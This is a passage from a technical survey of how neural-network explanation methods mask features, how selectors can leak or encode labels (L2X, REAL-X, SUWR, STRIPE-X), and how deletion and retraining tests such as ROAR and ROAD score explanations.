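The method, ReCalX, builds on temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw class scores by a number $T$ before turning them into probabilities. A $T$ above 1 makes the prediction less confident. ReCalX groups masks by the share of features they hide and fits a separate $T$ for each group, using 200 labelled examples with ten random maskings each. The tests used at least 5,000 new examples and covered four image classifiers on ImageNet and two kinds of network on tabular data.

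With pixels set to zero, ReCalX reduced the ResNet-50 image classifier's largest calibration error over all masking levels from 0.418 to 0.013. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on unmasked images, reduced it only to 0.181, and for a vision transformer it raised the error from 0.262 to 0.306. ReCalX lowered the largest error by at least 80% for every image model, whether pixels were set to zero or blurred. On the tabular data, the reductions ranged from 6.9% to 92.3%.

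These results show that masked predictions are often badly overconfident or underconfident, and that recalibrating with a few parameters corrects much of this on average. The benefit for explanations is less certain. On a dataset about electricity prices, removing the three features ranked highest after recalibration, then retraining the model, raised the loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the original ranking. Recalibrated explanations also changed less under tiny changes to the input, but this doesn't show that they are more accurate, since an explanation that always highlighted the same pixels would be perfectly stable.

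An earlier version, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), reports that recalibrated explanations agree better with the regions people consider important. This is weak evidence about the network, because an explanation that correctly showed the network relying on the spoon beside the chocolate sauce would do worse on this test.

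Decker and colleagues also give a bound for explaining a single input. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the mean squared difference between the explanation and the one from a perfectly calibrated network is at most twice the largest calibration error plus $\sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}$. At 95% confidence, the second term is 4.9 (with natural logarithms). If the explanation consists of Shapley values of a class probability, each value lies between −1 and 1, so the mean squared difference cannot exceed 4. The bound is therefore uninformative for such explanations at this confidence level, even if the calibration error is zero.

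Temperature scaling also preserves the order of the classes. If 80% of the photographs show dogs and the rest show cats, but the network answers "cat" on blank images, no temperature can bring its blank-image prediction closer to the true proportions than 0.5 for each class. Because ReCalX fits its temperatures to true labels, the corrected score measures information about the true class. To measure information about the network's own output, one could fit the temperatures to its predictions on the complete images.

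### The network reads one feature and ignores its copy

Suppose someone could compute the subset conditional perfectly. The result can still disagree with what most people would call an explanation of the network. Let $X_1$ be a fair bit and $X_2$ an exact copy of it. The network gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 if $X_1=1$ and 0.1 if $X_1=0$, and it ignores $X_2$. For the input $X_1=X_2=1$, the three ways of hiding features give these probabilities of class 1:

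| Feature kept | Conditional removal | Marginal removal | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| $X_2$ | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Under conditional removal, keeping $X_2=1$ means the hidden $X_1$ must also be 1, so the prediction stays at 0.9. Averaged over inputs, $X_2$ has 0.531 bits of mutual information with the output, the same as $X_1$. Since the two features tie, a search for the best single feature may return $X_2$ and leave out the only feature the network uses.

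The problem is milder for imperfect copies. If $X_2$ agrees with $X_1$ 95% of the time, it has 0.416 bits of information, less than $X_1$, so the search correctly returns $X_1$. But a ranking of individual features would still give $X_2$ more than three quarters as much credit as $X_1$.

The mathematics is correct. Knowing $X_2$ lets someone predict the output as well as knowing $X_1$ does, and mutual information measures this predictive value, not which inputs the network uses to compute the output.

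### Explaining the data or explaining the mechanism

Researchers disagree about which of the two an explanation should describe. Janzing and colleagues (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat the question as causal. They start from the difference between the network's output for one input and its average output, and ask how much each feature contributes to that difference when some values stay and the others are averaged over a distribution. The dispute is about which distribution to use. Covert and colleagues cite the paper for the benefits of marginal removal and for "interventional" approaches, which consider what happens when someone sets a feature to a value.

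The copied-feature example illustrates the argument for the mechanism. A network is a function, and anyone can set its inputs to any values and observe the output. Changing $X_2$ while keeping $X_1$ fixed never changes the output, so $X_2$ should get no credit. Advice based on conditional removal could mislead a user who tried to change the prediction by changing $X_2$. Marginal removal is also far easier to compute, because it only needs rows from the dataset.

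The argument for being faithful to the data is that marginal removal evaluates the network on inputs that never occur. Suppose a second network behaves exactly like the first when the two bits agree, but gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 when they differ. The bits never differ in real inputs, so users would never see this behaviour. Yet keeping $X_1=0$ and drawing $X_2$ at random gives class 1 a probability of $(0.1+0.99)/2=0.545$, even though the network gives it 0.1 on every real input with $X_1=0$. The network's arbitrary output on impossible inputs has turned evidence against class 1 into slight evidence for it.

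Supporters of the mechanism can answer that this reaction is a real property of the network and matters if the inputs change after deployment. That is a good reason to test the network on such inputs, but a weaker reason to mix the result into the explanation of an ordinary prediction.

Covert and colleagues recommend conditional removal for finding relationships in the data and hidden influences, such as bias from a sensitive attribute. They consider interventional approaches potentially preferable when the user wants to know how the model calculates its predictions. Suppose a lender's network uses postcodes and ignores ethnicity, and the two are strongly related. An auditor who wants to know whether decisions are related to ethnicity should use conditional removal, which gives ethnicity a high score. An engineer who wants to know whether deleting the ethnicity column would change any decision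 should use marginal removal, which gives ethnicity a score of zero.

Information theory still applies if we choose the mechanism. Drawing each feature independently from its marginal distribution creates an artificial population with independent features, and the four-line derivation holds exactly for that population. In the copied-feature example, $X_1$ then has 0.531 bits of mutual information with the output and $X_2$ has none. These values measure information in an experiment where someone sets each feature at random, and many of the resulting inputs may be unlike any the network was trained on.

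The derivation can fail when the values for all the hidden features are taken from one random row, as in KernelSHAP's default. The artificial population then depends on which features are hidden, so $H(Y)$ is no longer constant. For the network that reacts to disagreeing bits, the average probability of class 1 is 0.5 when both bits are hidden and 0.745 when only $X_2$ is hidden, so $H(Y)$ falls from 1 bit to 0.82 bits. A search that drops $H(Y)$ and minimises the conditional entropy can therefore choose a subset with less mutual information.

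## Can the choice of subset give away the answer?

The subset conditional describes what the values $x_S$ reveal about the class when someone fixes $S$ before looking at the input. A selector picks $S$ after processing the whole input, so its choice can also carry information. Suppose a selector has to explain a model's predictions of whether a patient has pneumonia or a common cold. It returns the patient's height whenever the complete record points to pneumonia, and the patient's hair colour whenever it points to a cold. Neither feature is related to the disease, but anyone who knows the rule can read the diagnosis from which of the two appears. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives this example. Researchers call this encoding, or leakage.

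### One pixel for ten digits

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found encoding in L2X. They trained it on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and let the selector keep only one of the 784 pixels in each image. The surrogate model still identified the digit correctly in 96.0% of test images, compared with 97.8% for a network given every pixel. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, so the surrogate must infer the digit from the pixel's position, using a code it learned jointly with the selector.

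The choice of subset can carry more than enough information to encode the label. A selector that keeps at most one pixel of a 784-pixel image has 785 possible masks, counting the empty one, so its choice can carry up to 9.6 bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes 3.3 bits. Choosing ten words from a 400-word film review can carry up to 64 bits, while a positive or negative verdict carries at most 1 bit.

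Jethani and colleagues use this counting in their Lemma 1 to show that the best possible selector keeps at most one feature if the input determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the training objective penalizes larger subsets more. The selector can assign each class its own feature, classify the input, and keep only the feature for that class. The surrogate then maps the feature's position back to the class, so its predictions are always right. A selector that keeps more features can't predict better and incurs a larger penalty. If the input leaves the class uncertain, the same argument requires one mask for every level of confidence that the surrogate has to express, and a 28×28 image already has 307,721 masks that keep at most two pixels.

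Lemma 2 concerns features that only determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues call these control flow features and give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, cardiac imaging helps to predict whether a patient with chest pain will die. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The lemma assumes that the label comes from a decision tree whose leaves use different sets of features, and it concludes that the best selector drops the features that occur only at the branches. The proof compares a selector that shows the branch and leaf features with one that shows only the leaf features. Since each leaf has its own set, the surrogate can infer the branch from which features are visible. Both selectors therefore predict equally well, but the second shows fewer features. So when troponin is normal, a doctor would see the X-ray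 but not the troponin value that was the reason for consulting it.

L2X has no penalty per feature, but it has the same problem if the user sets $k$ to the smallest number that still predicts well. Jethani and colleagues tuned every method in roughly this way, choosing the smallest explanations whose accuracy stayed within 5% of the full network's. The 96.0% is therefore the result of a natural way of tuning, and L2X may encode less at larger $k$.

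### Training the predictor on coin flips

To expose codes of this kind, Jethani and colleagues train a separate model, EVAL-X, to predict the label from inputs in which a coin flip decides whether to hide each feature. Like a surrogate model trained on randomly chosen subsets, EVAL-X approximates the subset conditional, and it never gets a chance to learn a particular selector's code. Their own explanation method, REAL-X, uses the same trick during training. It trains its predictor on coin-flip masks and trains the selector to do well with that predictor, at a price per feature. As a control they built BASE-X, which shares REAL-X's optimisation procedure but trains the selector and predictor together. On the digits, the methods did as follows:

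| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

L2X's 11.4% is about what someone would get by always guessing the same digit. This figure is an extrapolation, because EVAL-X practically never had just one visible pixel in training, where coin flips left about 392 of the 784 pixels visible, give or take a few dozen. The conclusion about L2X still holds, because no single pixel identifies a digit. REAL-X also has an advantage in this comparison, because its predictor and EVAL-X are trained the same way.

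Tests that don't use that procedure support the same conclusion. Two radiologists ranked the methods' selections for 50 chest X-rays, which showed either an enlarged or a normal heart, by whether they were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. On three synthetic tasks, in which the sign of an eleventh feature decides which formula produces the label, REAL-X selected that feature for every input. L2X selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs and INVASE for 38% to 47%. Lemma 2 predicts 0% for both, and Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete optimisation and to selection limits that left L2X room for an extra feature.

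They could also check EVAL-X itself on these tasks by training a separate model for each subset, because eleven features have only 2,048 subsets. EVAL-X scored the methods slightly lower than these models did but ranked them in nearly the same order.

### Two bits and their sum

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, reduce the problem to two independent fair bits, with their sum as the label $Y$. The sum is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so $H(Y)=1.5$ bits. If the explanation always shows the first bit, the sum still depends on the other one. That leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the first bit has 0.5 bits of mutual information with the sum. Now let the selector vary its choice:

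| First bit | Second bit | Sum | What the selector shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | first bit = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | second bit = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | second bit = 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

The four displays all differ, so each one determines both bits and therefore their sum. This selector conveys the full 1.5 bits of information about the sum while showing 0.75 features on average, whereas a fixed subset would have to show both features. The code also works if the selector must show exactly one feature, since "first bit = 0" can replace the empty display. If hidden bits are filled with zeros, as in L2X, they look the same as visible 0s, but a selector limited to one feature can still convey 1 bit of information, twice as much as a fixed choice of one feature.

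The example contradicts L2X's Theorem 1 if $X_S$ includes the positions. The theorem's rule picks the subset with the shortest average message for each input. Here either bit gives the true sum a probability of 1/2, so the message length is 1 bit for every input, whichever bit is shown. Always showing the first bit therefore satisfies the rule and, by the theorem, should maximise the mutual information. But it conveys only 0.5 bits, while the selector in the table conveys 1.5 bits.

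The proof's use of the same $p(y|x_S)$ for every selector fails here. The rule still gives a valid bound, because a receiver who also sees the positions could use a code designed from $x_S$ alone. That code's average message length is therefore never below the uncertainty that remains given both $x_S$ and the positions.

### When does a selection leak?

Oosterhuis and colleagues define two kinds of leakage. A selector has no label leakage if the fact that it chose $S$ adds nothing about the label:

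$$p(y|x_S)=p(y|x_S,\ \text{the selector chose } S).$$

It has no feature leakage if the same holds for the hidden values:

$$p(x_{\bar S}|x_S)=p(x_{\bar S}|x_S,\ \text{the selector chose } S).$$

The selector in the table fails both tests. If we know only that the first bit is 1, sums of 1 and 2 are equally likely. If we also know that the selector revealed that bit, the second bit must be 1 and the sum must be 2. A selector can also leak a hidden feature unrelated to the label, which is feature leakage without label leakage.

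From these definitions, they derive that a selector that works from the input alone has no leakage if and only if its probability of returning $S$ depends only on the values in $S$. One pair of inputs is enough to show a violation. For example, (1,1) and (1,0) have the same first bit, but the selector returns that bit alone for only one of them.

Their method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), meets the condition by construction. It starts with every feature hidden and repeats two steps:

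1. Decide whether to stop, using only the visible values.
2. If not, choose one or more new features to reveal, again using only the visible values.

SUWR keeps every feature it reveals in the explanation, so its selection can't depend on or leak a value that remains hidden at the end. Suppose the label is the product of two fair bits. SUWR can reveal the first bit and stop if it is 0, since the product must then be 0. Otherwise, it reveals the second bit. This always gives the right label and shows 1.5 features on average. A selector that leaks can also always be right while showing only 0.25 features on average, by showing nothing when the product is 0 and one bit when it is 1.

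To guarantee that it doesn't leak, SUWR chooses the first feature without seeing any values. It therefore starts the same way for every input, choosing the same feature or drawing one from the same distribution. If all combinations of feature values are possible, this is true of any selector without leakage that chooses exactly one feature. Changing one feature's value must not affect the probability of choosing any other feature. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the change can't affect the probability of choosing that feature either. Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that, under the same assumption about feature values, SUWR can represent every selector without leakage.

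SUWR also has to run the selector at every step, which is slow for inputs with many features. On pictures of clothing, it revealed patches of 3 × 3 pixels to shorten the process. The guarantee covers the features used by SUWR's own predictor, so a user who wants to explain an existing network would first have to train SUWR to imitate it.

To find out which methods leak, Oosterhuis and colleagues took all 1,024 combinations of ten bits, with a label computed from products of pairs. They used linear programming to approximate the best accuracy that a selector without leakage can reach for a given average number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet (a network for tables with built-in feature selection) all exceeded this limit, which is possible only with leakage. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features. SUWR came close to the limit without exceeding it. On held-out data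 from the tasks with a switching feature, SUWR had the highest AUC of the five methods. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that leakage gives the other methods more ways to overfit.

### A switch that REAL-X leaves out

REAL-X was designed to prevent encoding, and its predictor can't learn a code from the selector. But the selector still sees the whole input, so hidden values can influence which subset it shows. Puli and colleagues give a definition that covers this case. Let $E_v$ be 1 if the selector chooses the subset $v$ and 0 otherwise. An explanation encodes if, for some displays that occur with positive probability, the label and $E_v$ are dependent given the visible values. In practice this is the same condition as label leakage. If an explanation doesn't encode, a reader can predict the label from the visible values alone, because the choice of subset adds no information about it.

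In their example, the input has three fair bits $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label agrees with $a$ 90% of the time if $c=1$ and with $b$ 90% of the time if $c=0$, so $c$ is a switch. The losses below are averages in bits, with a perfect subset conditional as the predictor:

| What the explanation shows | Loss |
|---|---|
| always the switch $c$ | 1 |
| always $a$ | 0.88 |
| $a$ if $c=1$, $b$ if $c=0$ | 0.64 |
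| $c$ and the bit it points to | 0.47 |

The third row encodes because it uses the switch to choose a feature but leaves the switch out of the explanation. It has the lowest loss of any explanation with one feature, and a perfect EVAL-X would score it above both explanations that don't encode. Puli and colleagues prove that the explanation with the best EVAL-X score never encodes, but this holds only if its size is unlimited. They then trained REAL-X to select one feature on simulated data with a switch, and its choices matched the third row's rule for at least 80% of inputs. On a task built from photographs of cats and dogs, where a colour patch determines which photograph counts, its choices matched the rule for every input. REAL-X had included the switch in tests by Jethani and colleagues, but they had tuned the penalty per feature for accuracy, which allowed it to select the switch as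 well as other features.

Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, adds a penalty to the EVAL-X loss. The penalty is $\alpha$ times the average mutual information between $E_v$ and the label given the visible values, which is 0 exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. In the example, this mutual information is 0.147 bits for the third row. With $\alpha=20$, the value they use throughout, the loss rises from 0.64 to 3.57 bits. The loss of an explanation that doesn't encode can't exceed $H(Y)$, here 1 bit, so a higher loss is a sign of encoding. This bound holds for exact quantities. In practice, trained models estimate the mutual information, and a large $\alpha$ multiplies their errors.

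They used the score on explanations that a language model, Llama 3, wrote for short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow". A second sentence in each review either confirmed the first or asked the reader to swap the adjectives. They told the model to list every word on which it had based its selection. For more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective applied to the film. The penalised loss was 2.78 nats, compared with an $H(Y)$ of 0.69 nats.

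### Random values in place of blanks

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) want to keep joint training in *Hide&Seek*, because a predictor that must handle every possible subset is hard to train. They blame the fixed filler for the problem. Suppose a café's profit depends on the temperature, which determines whether customers buy hot or iced drinks. If the filler is 0, the selector can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that 0 means "warm". The temperature then seems unimportant on those days.

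Their method replaces a proportion of each feature with a random value:

$$z_j=m_jx_j+(1-m_j)\hat x_j,$$

where $m_j$ is the soft mask's entry and $\hat x_j$ is a draw from that feature's values in the data. They call leakage impossible if the altered inputs follow the same distribution as the originals, and they say that drawing the hidden values conditionally on the visible ones guarantees this for yes-or-no masks. Since such draws are hard to make, the method draws each feature independently. To exploit that, the predictor would have to learn how features normally occur together and then recognise unusual combinations. Ellinson and colleagues report no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features.

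Even if the altered inputs have the same distribution as the originals, the selector can still leak the label when its choice depends on hidden values. Let $x_1$ be a fair bit that equals the label, and $x_2$ an independent fair bit. The selector always hides $x_1$, and it keeps $x_2$ only if the two agree. Because the features are independent, replacing the hidden ones with random draws leaves the input distribution unchanged. But the second feature now agrees with the label 75% of the time, which gives the predictor 0.19 bits about the label that $x_2$ doesn't contain. Training is unlikely to produce this code, since showing $x_1$ alone gives the full bit. Such a code could be useful when the label depends on many features at once.

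Ellinson and colleagues also list REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage. That is right if leakage means that the predictor has learned the selector's code, but not under the definitions of Oosterhuis and Puli, which also count a selection that depends on hidden values.

### Searching against a frozen network

GNNExplainer and the mask searches for images train no selector and leave the network unchanged, so the network cannot learn to read one of ten digits from the position of a single pixel. For example, it cannot learn that a pixel in the top left corner means "3". L2X's original results on film reviews avoid this problem too, because Chen and colleagues ran the original network on the selected words.

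A frozen network can still respond to the shape of a mask. Suppose a network trained to read white digits on a black background receives an all-white image, and black replaces the masked pixels. A search can draw a 3 by keeping only the white pixels along its outline. The kept pixels all have the same value, so the digit comes entirely from their positions. Similarly, a graph in which every node connects to every other contains every small pattern, including a house and a ring. A search for the class "house" can delete edges until a house remains, regardless of why the network predicted "house" for the complete graph.

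Encoding in Puli and colleagues' sense doesn't need a filler at all, because their definition applies to any rule that turns a whole input into a subset, and a search for the best subset is such a rule. They extend it to explanations of a model by drawing the label from the model's output. Take a frozen network that computes the probabilities in the example with the switch, and search for the best single feature with a perfect subset conditional. For $a=1$ and $b=0$, the scores are (in bits, lower is better):

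| | Network's probability of class 1 | Show $a$ | Show $b$ | Show $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c=1$ | 0.9 | **0.64** | 1.61 | 1 |
| $c=0$ | 0.1 | 1.61 | **0.64** | 1 |

Flipping $c$ changes the explanation from $a$ to $b$, but the search never returns $c$. This is another encoding explanation, and it arises without any training.

Puli and colleagues test a rule that comes close to an experiment on this point. For each input, it selects the single feature that gives the likelier class the highest probability, which amounts to a search with the one-class score. They find that the rule encodes on their simulated data, where its penalised loss is above $H(Y)$. On the cats and dogs data, the loss is 1.30 nats, and $H(Y)$ is again 0.69. Their example is a reviewer who had a terrible day and found the film "not great". "Not great" is the reason for the negative verdict, but the rule returns "terrible"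 because that word is generally a stronger sign of a negative review.

Long inputs make it easy to select words that give away the predicted class. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), a rule selected words from film reviews using the network's predicted labels and no other access to the network. Ten words per review were enough for an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7%, within the 10% margin the paper allows below the accuracy on complete reviews. Almost any long review contains ten words that usually go with a given verdict, and a search that starts from the predicted class can find them. A high score for the subset is therefore weak evidence that the network relied on those words.

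How much this matters depends on the limit on subset size. If the class probabilities given the selected values equal the full prediction for every input, the choice of subset adds no information about the class, so the explanation can't encode. In the switch example, a limit of two features is enough to meet this condition, because the search can show $c$ and the bit it points to. Under a tighter limit, a user can compare the network's prediction with the probability supported by the visible values. If the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 but the visible value $a=1$ alone supports only 0.7, hidden features must account for the difference.

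The condition that Oosterhuis and colleagues derive also suggests a way to check any search, which is to keep the selected values, replace the hidden ones with values from similar inputs, and run the search again. If the search returns a different subset, hidden values influenced the original choice. Most searches will fail this check for some inputs, since only a rule that ignores hidden values always passes. A search that uses the whole input is still reasonable for someone who wants to know what the network used, as long as they don't assume that the features it left out had no influence.

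## Do tests that delete or keep the selected features measure information?

Researchers who propose an explanation method usually test it by deleting or keeping the features it ranked highest, running a network on the edited input, and measuring how much the prediction worsens. The tests differ in which network they run and what they record, so each would measure a different kind of information if it worked.

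### Deletion, insertion and retraining

A deletion test replaces features with a filler, most important first, and records the probability of the target class after each step. An insertion test starts from only filler and restores the features, most important first. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) defines the score as the area under the resulting probability curve. A good ranking therefore has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. For text, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) edits 5% of the tokens per step and records how often the predicted class flips.

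Let $x_R$ be the features that remain after a deletion. If the network's output on the edited input equalled the subset conditional for $x_R$, the drop in the log-probability of class $c$ would be

$$\log p(c|x)-\log p(c|x_R)=\mathrm{pmi}(x,c)-\mathrm{pmi}(x_R,c),$$

which is the pointwise information that the deleted features add to the remaining ones. For a fixed set of deleted features, averaging over inputs and over classes drawn from the full prediction gives $I(X;Y)-I(X_R;Y)$. The tests in use plot the probability instead of its logarithm, usually follow only one class, and rely on a filler that can move the prediction by itself. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of explanation methods is highly sensitive to the choice of filler. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean-coloured and blurred fillers, but the outcome is then a ranking for that particular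 mixture.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduces remove and retrain (ROAR), a test that trains new networks on images with deleted pixels because the original network was not trained on such images. For each explanation method and each share of deleted pixels, the test trains a new network five times and measures its accuracy on the true labels. On artificial data, accuracy stayed flat until 75% of the features were gone and the test began to delete informative ones.

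If ROAR worked perfectly, it would measure the mutual information between the remaining input and the true class. This quantity depends on the dataset and the ranking, and much less on the network being explained, as *GANMEX* (2020) also points out. For example, if a network uses $X_1$ but not its copy $X_2$, deleting $X_1$ doesn't reduce a retrained network's accuracy, because it can learn to use $X_2$ instead. The original ROAR paper acknowledges that accuracy might not fall until all the features in a fully redundant group are removed.

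Redundancy makes flat accuracy curves hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues, who developed InputIBA, ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation ranked the pixels, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of them were gone. As with the edges that *GNNX-BENCH* removed, either the methods ranked the pixels poorly or the remaining pixels repeat the evidence in the deleted ones.

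### How much accuracy does a bit allow?

ROAR reports accuracy, which is not the same thing as information. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the relation for two equally common classes. If the remaining input has $I$ bits of mutual information with the class, the best possible classifier has an accuracy between

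$$\frac{I+1}{2}\ \le\ \mathrm{Acc}\ \le\ H_2^{-1}(1-I),$$

where $H_2$ is the entropy of a two-way choice and $H_2^{-1}$ returns the probability above one half that has the given entropy.

If the best guess from a remaining input is right with probability $a$, that input leaves $H_2(a)$ bits of uncertainty about the class and so provides $1-H_2(a)$ bits of information. The average of $a$ over inputs is the accuracy, and the average of $1-H_2(a)$ is the mutual information. Because $1-H_2(a)$ is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that a given accuracy requires the least information when every input has the same $a$, which gives the upper bound. The lower bound is reached when each input either determines the class or reveals nothing about it.

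Half a bit is therefore compatible with any accuracy from 75% to 89%, and two deletions can come out in the wrong order:

| What remains after the deletion | Mutual information with the class | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| settles the class for half the images, reveals nothing for the others | 0.50 bits | 75% |
| allows a guess that is right 80% of the time for every image | 0.28 bits | 80% |

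ROAR would rank the deletion in the upper row higher because accuracy falls further, even though that deletion leaves almost twice as much information. Rong and colleagues use accuracy as a stand-in for mutual information because more information "almost always" gives higher accuracy. This substitution is reasonable for large differences between methods but not for small ones.

### Holes that reveal the class

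Their main result concerns leakage. The previous section described how a selector can give away the class through its choice of features, and the same thing happens when a retrained network sees where the holes are. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after filling. The information that $x'$ and $M$ jointly carry about $C$ can be added up in either order, which gives

$$I(x';C)=\underbrace{I(C;x'|M)}_{\text{feature information}}+\underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}}-\underbrace{I(C;M|x')}_{\text{mitigator}}.$$

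The left side of the equation determines the test result. If the filler is a constant that never occurs in real images, the filled image reveals the mask. The mitigator is then zero, and all the class information in the mask's shape counts toward the score.

Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of a picture, and an explanation method marks the object perfectly. Deleting the marked pixels removes the object, but the position of the hole still reveals the side. The mask information is 1 bit, and the feature information is 0 bits if the background reveals nothing about the side. The retrained network is always right, so ROAR gives this perfect explanation the worst possible score.

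Rong and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with masks from eight methods: Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, each in its plain form and in three variants that combine heatmaps from noisy copies of the image. A network trained on the masks alone reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for one trained on the full images. A separate small network could tell the constant filler from original pixels with almost no errors, so the mitigator was close to zero.

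The masks clearly carry a lot of information about the class. But the decomposition doesn't show that the pixels carry little, because it attributes any information found in both the mask and the pixels to the mask. If the background in the left-or-right task contained the object's shadow, the remaining pixels would determine the class by themselves, but the feature information would still be 0.

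### Filling holes so that they don't show

The remedy is to fill the deleted pixels so that their locations are hidden. Rong and colleagues set each deleted pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Some of those neighbours may also be deleted, so they find all the missing values together by solving a system of linear equations, which a computer can do quickly. They also add a little random noise to keep a network from recognising filled pixels by their exact averages.

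A consistent test should give about the same ranking of methods whether it deletes the most important pixels first or the least important first. With a constant filler it didn't. Among four variants of Integrated Gradients, the one called SmoothGrad came out worst in one order and best in the other. With the new filling, both orders ranked the four identically. Over all eight methods, the rank correlations (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation, −1 for a reversed order) were as follows, with Food-101 as a second dataset of larger photographs:

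| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, constant | CIFAR-10, new filling | Food-101, constant | Food-101, new filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| most vs least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| most vs least important first, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| retraining vs none, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| retraining vs none, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

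The bottom two rows support skipping the retraining. The resulting test, ROAD (remove and debias), took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, while ROAR took 3,903 seconds.

The evidence on whether the two orders give consistent rankings is mixed. On Food-101, ROAD's rankings for the two orders were unrelated, and those from the constant filler agreed more closely. Rong and colleagues explain that the curves of different methods lie very close together on this dataset, so small differences change the rankings. They also suggest that leakage may cause a major share of the inconsistency, but one of their own experiments counts against this. On CIFAR-10, a generative network that paints in the missing pixels hid the mask even better than linear filling, yet the correlation between the two orders was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. The painted images sometimes contained new patterns,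 such as markings on a dog's coat, so hiding the mask may have added a different error.

Two tests can also agree because they share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed heatmaps without using the model or the data. By the data processing inequality, this can't add information about the network, yet it often improved the ROAR score. They trace the improvement to a preference for blurry masks, which they also found in ROAD. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues smoothed InputIBA's heatmaps, its ROAR result rose to the level of the best methods. This is probably because deleting a compact patch removes a pixel together with the neighbours that duplicate it. The score then correctly reflects the patch's importance for the class, but it is weak evidence of how well the original heatmap described the network.

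### Logic gates with known answers

Photographs aren't labelled with the pixels that determine their class. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, therefore built datasets from logical rules, so that they could work out every sufficient subset of the input values. In the simplest version, an input has eight values. Two feed an AND gate, two an OR gate, two an XOR gate, and two are irrelevant. A top-level gate (AND, OR or XOR) combines the three results into the label. Other versions use three values per gate or four possible values per position. They generated every possible input, between 256 and 65,536 per dataset, and mainly analysed networks that classified all held-out inputs correctly.

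In the versions with two values per gate, an ideal mask could hide at least 80% of the values on average over the test set without losing accuracy when the top-level gate is AND or OR, and 40% when it is XOR. For example, if the top-level gate is OR and the lower OR gate receives a 1, that value alone determines the label, so the mask can hide the other seven.

They then applied twelve explanation methods to convolutional networks and transformers, hid the low-scoring values, and trained new networks on the rest, 33,600 networks in total. Every method sometimes ranked a necessary value below an irrelevant one. Yet the retrained networks were more accurate than the truth tables allow when the hidden values are treated as unknown.

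This excess alone doesn't prove that the masks leak. A hidden AND gate with two fair inputs is false three times out of four, so a network can guess well without reading the mask. When Schwenke and Atzmueller accounted for such guesses, the excess shrank to around zero for AND and OR at the top, but stayed large for XOR.

In a more direct check, they looked for pairs of inputs whose relevant values looked the same after masking, but which the retrained network assigned to different classes, in agreement with the original network. The retrained network must have used the irrelevant positions to tell them apart, and which of those positions are hidden depends on the complete input. For several methods, including Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, such pairs were rare on the simple datasets. On the dataset with four possible values and XOR at the top, they occurred consistently for every method.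 Because the retrained networks learned to infer the class from these positions, the result is more a warning about ROAR than evidence about what the original networks respond to.

### Soft masks and fidelity scores on graphs

Graph researchers use a pair of fidelity scores, which correspond to deletion and preservation. With $G$ for the graph, $G_S$ for the explanation and $y$ for the label,

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+=\mathbb{E}\big[p(y|G)-p(y|G\setminus G_S)\big],\qquad \mathrm{Fid}_-=\mathbb{E}\big[p(y|G)-p(y|G_S)\big],$$

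where both averages run over the test graphs and every probability comes from the original network. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) interprets a high $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ as a sign that the explanation is necessary and a low $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ as a sign that it is sufficient. The complete graph gets the best value on both, so the scores only make sense at a fixed size.

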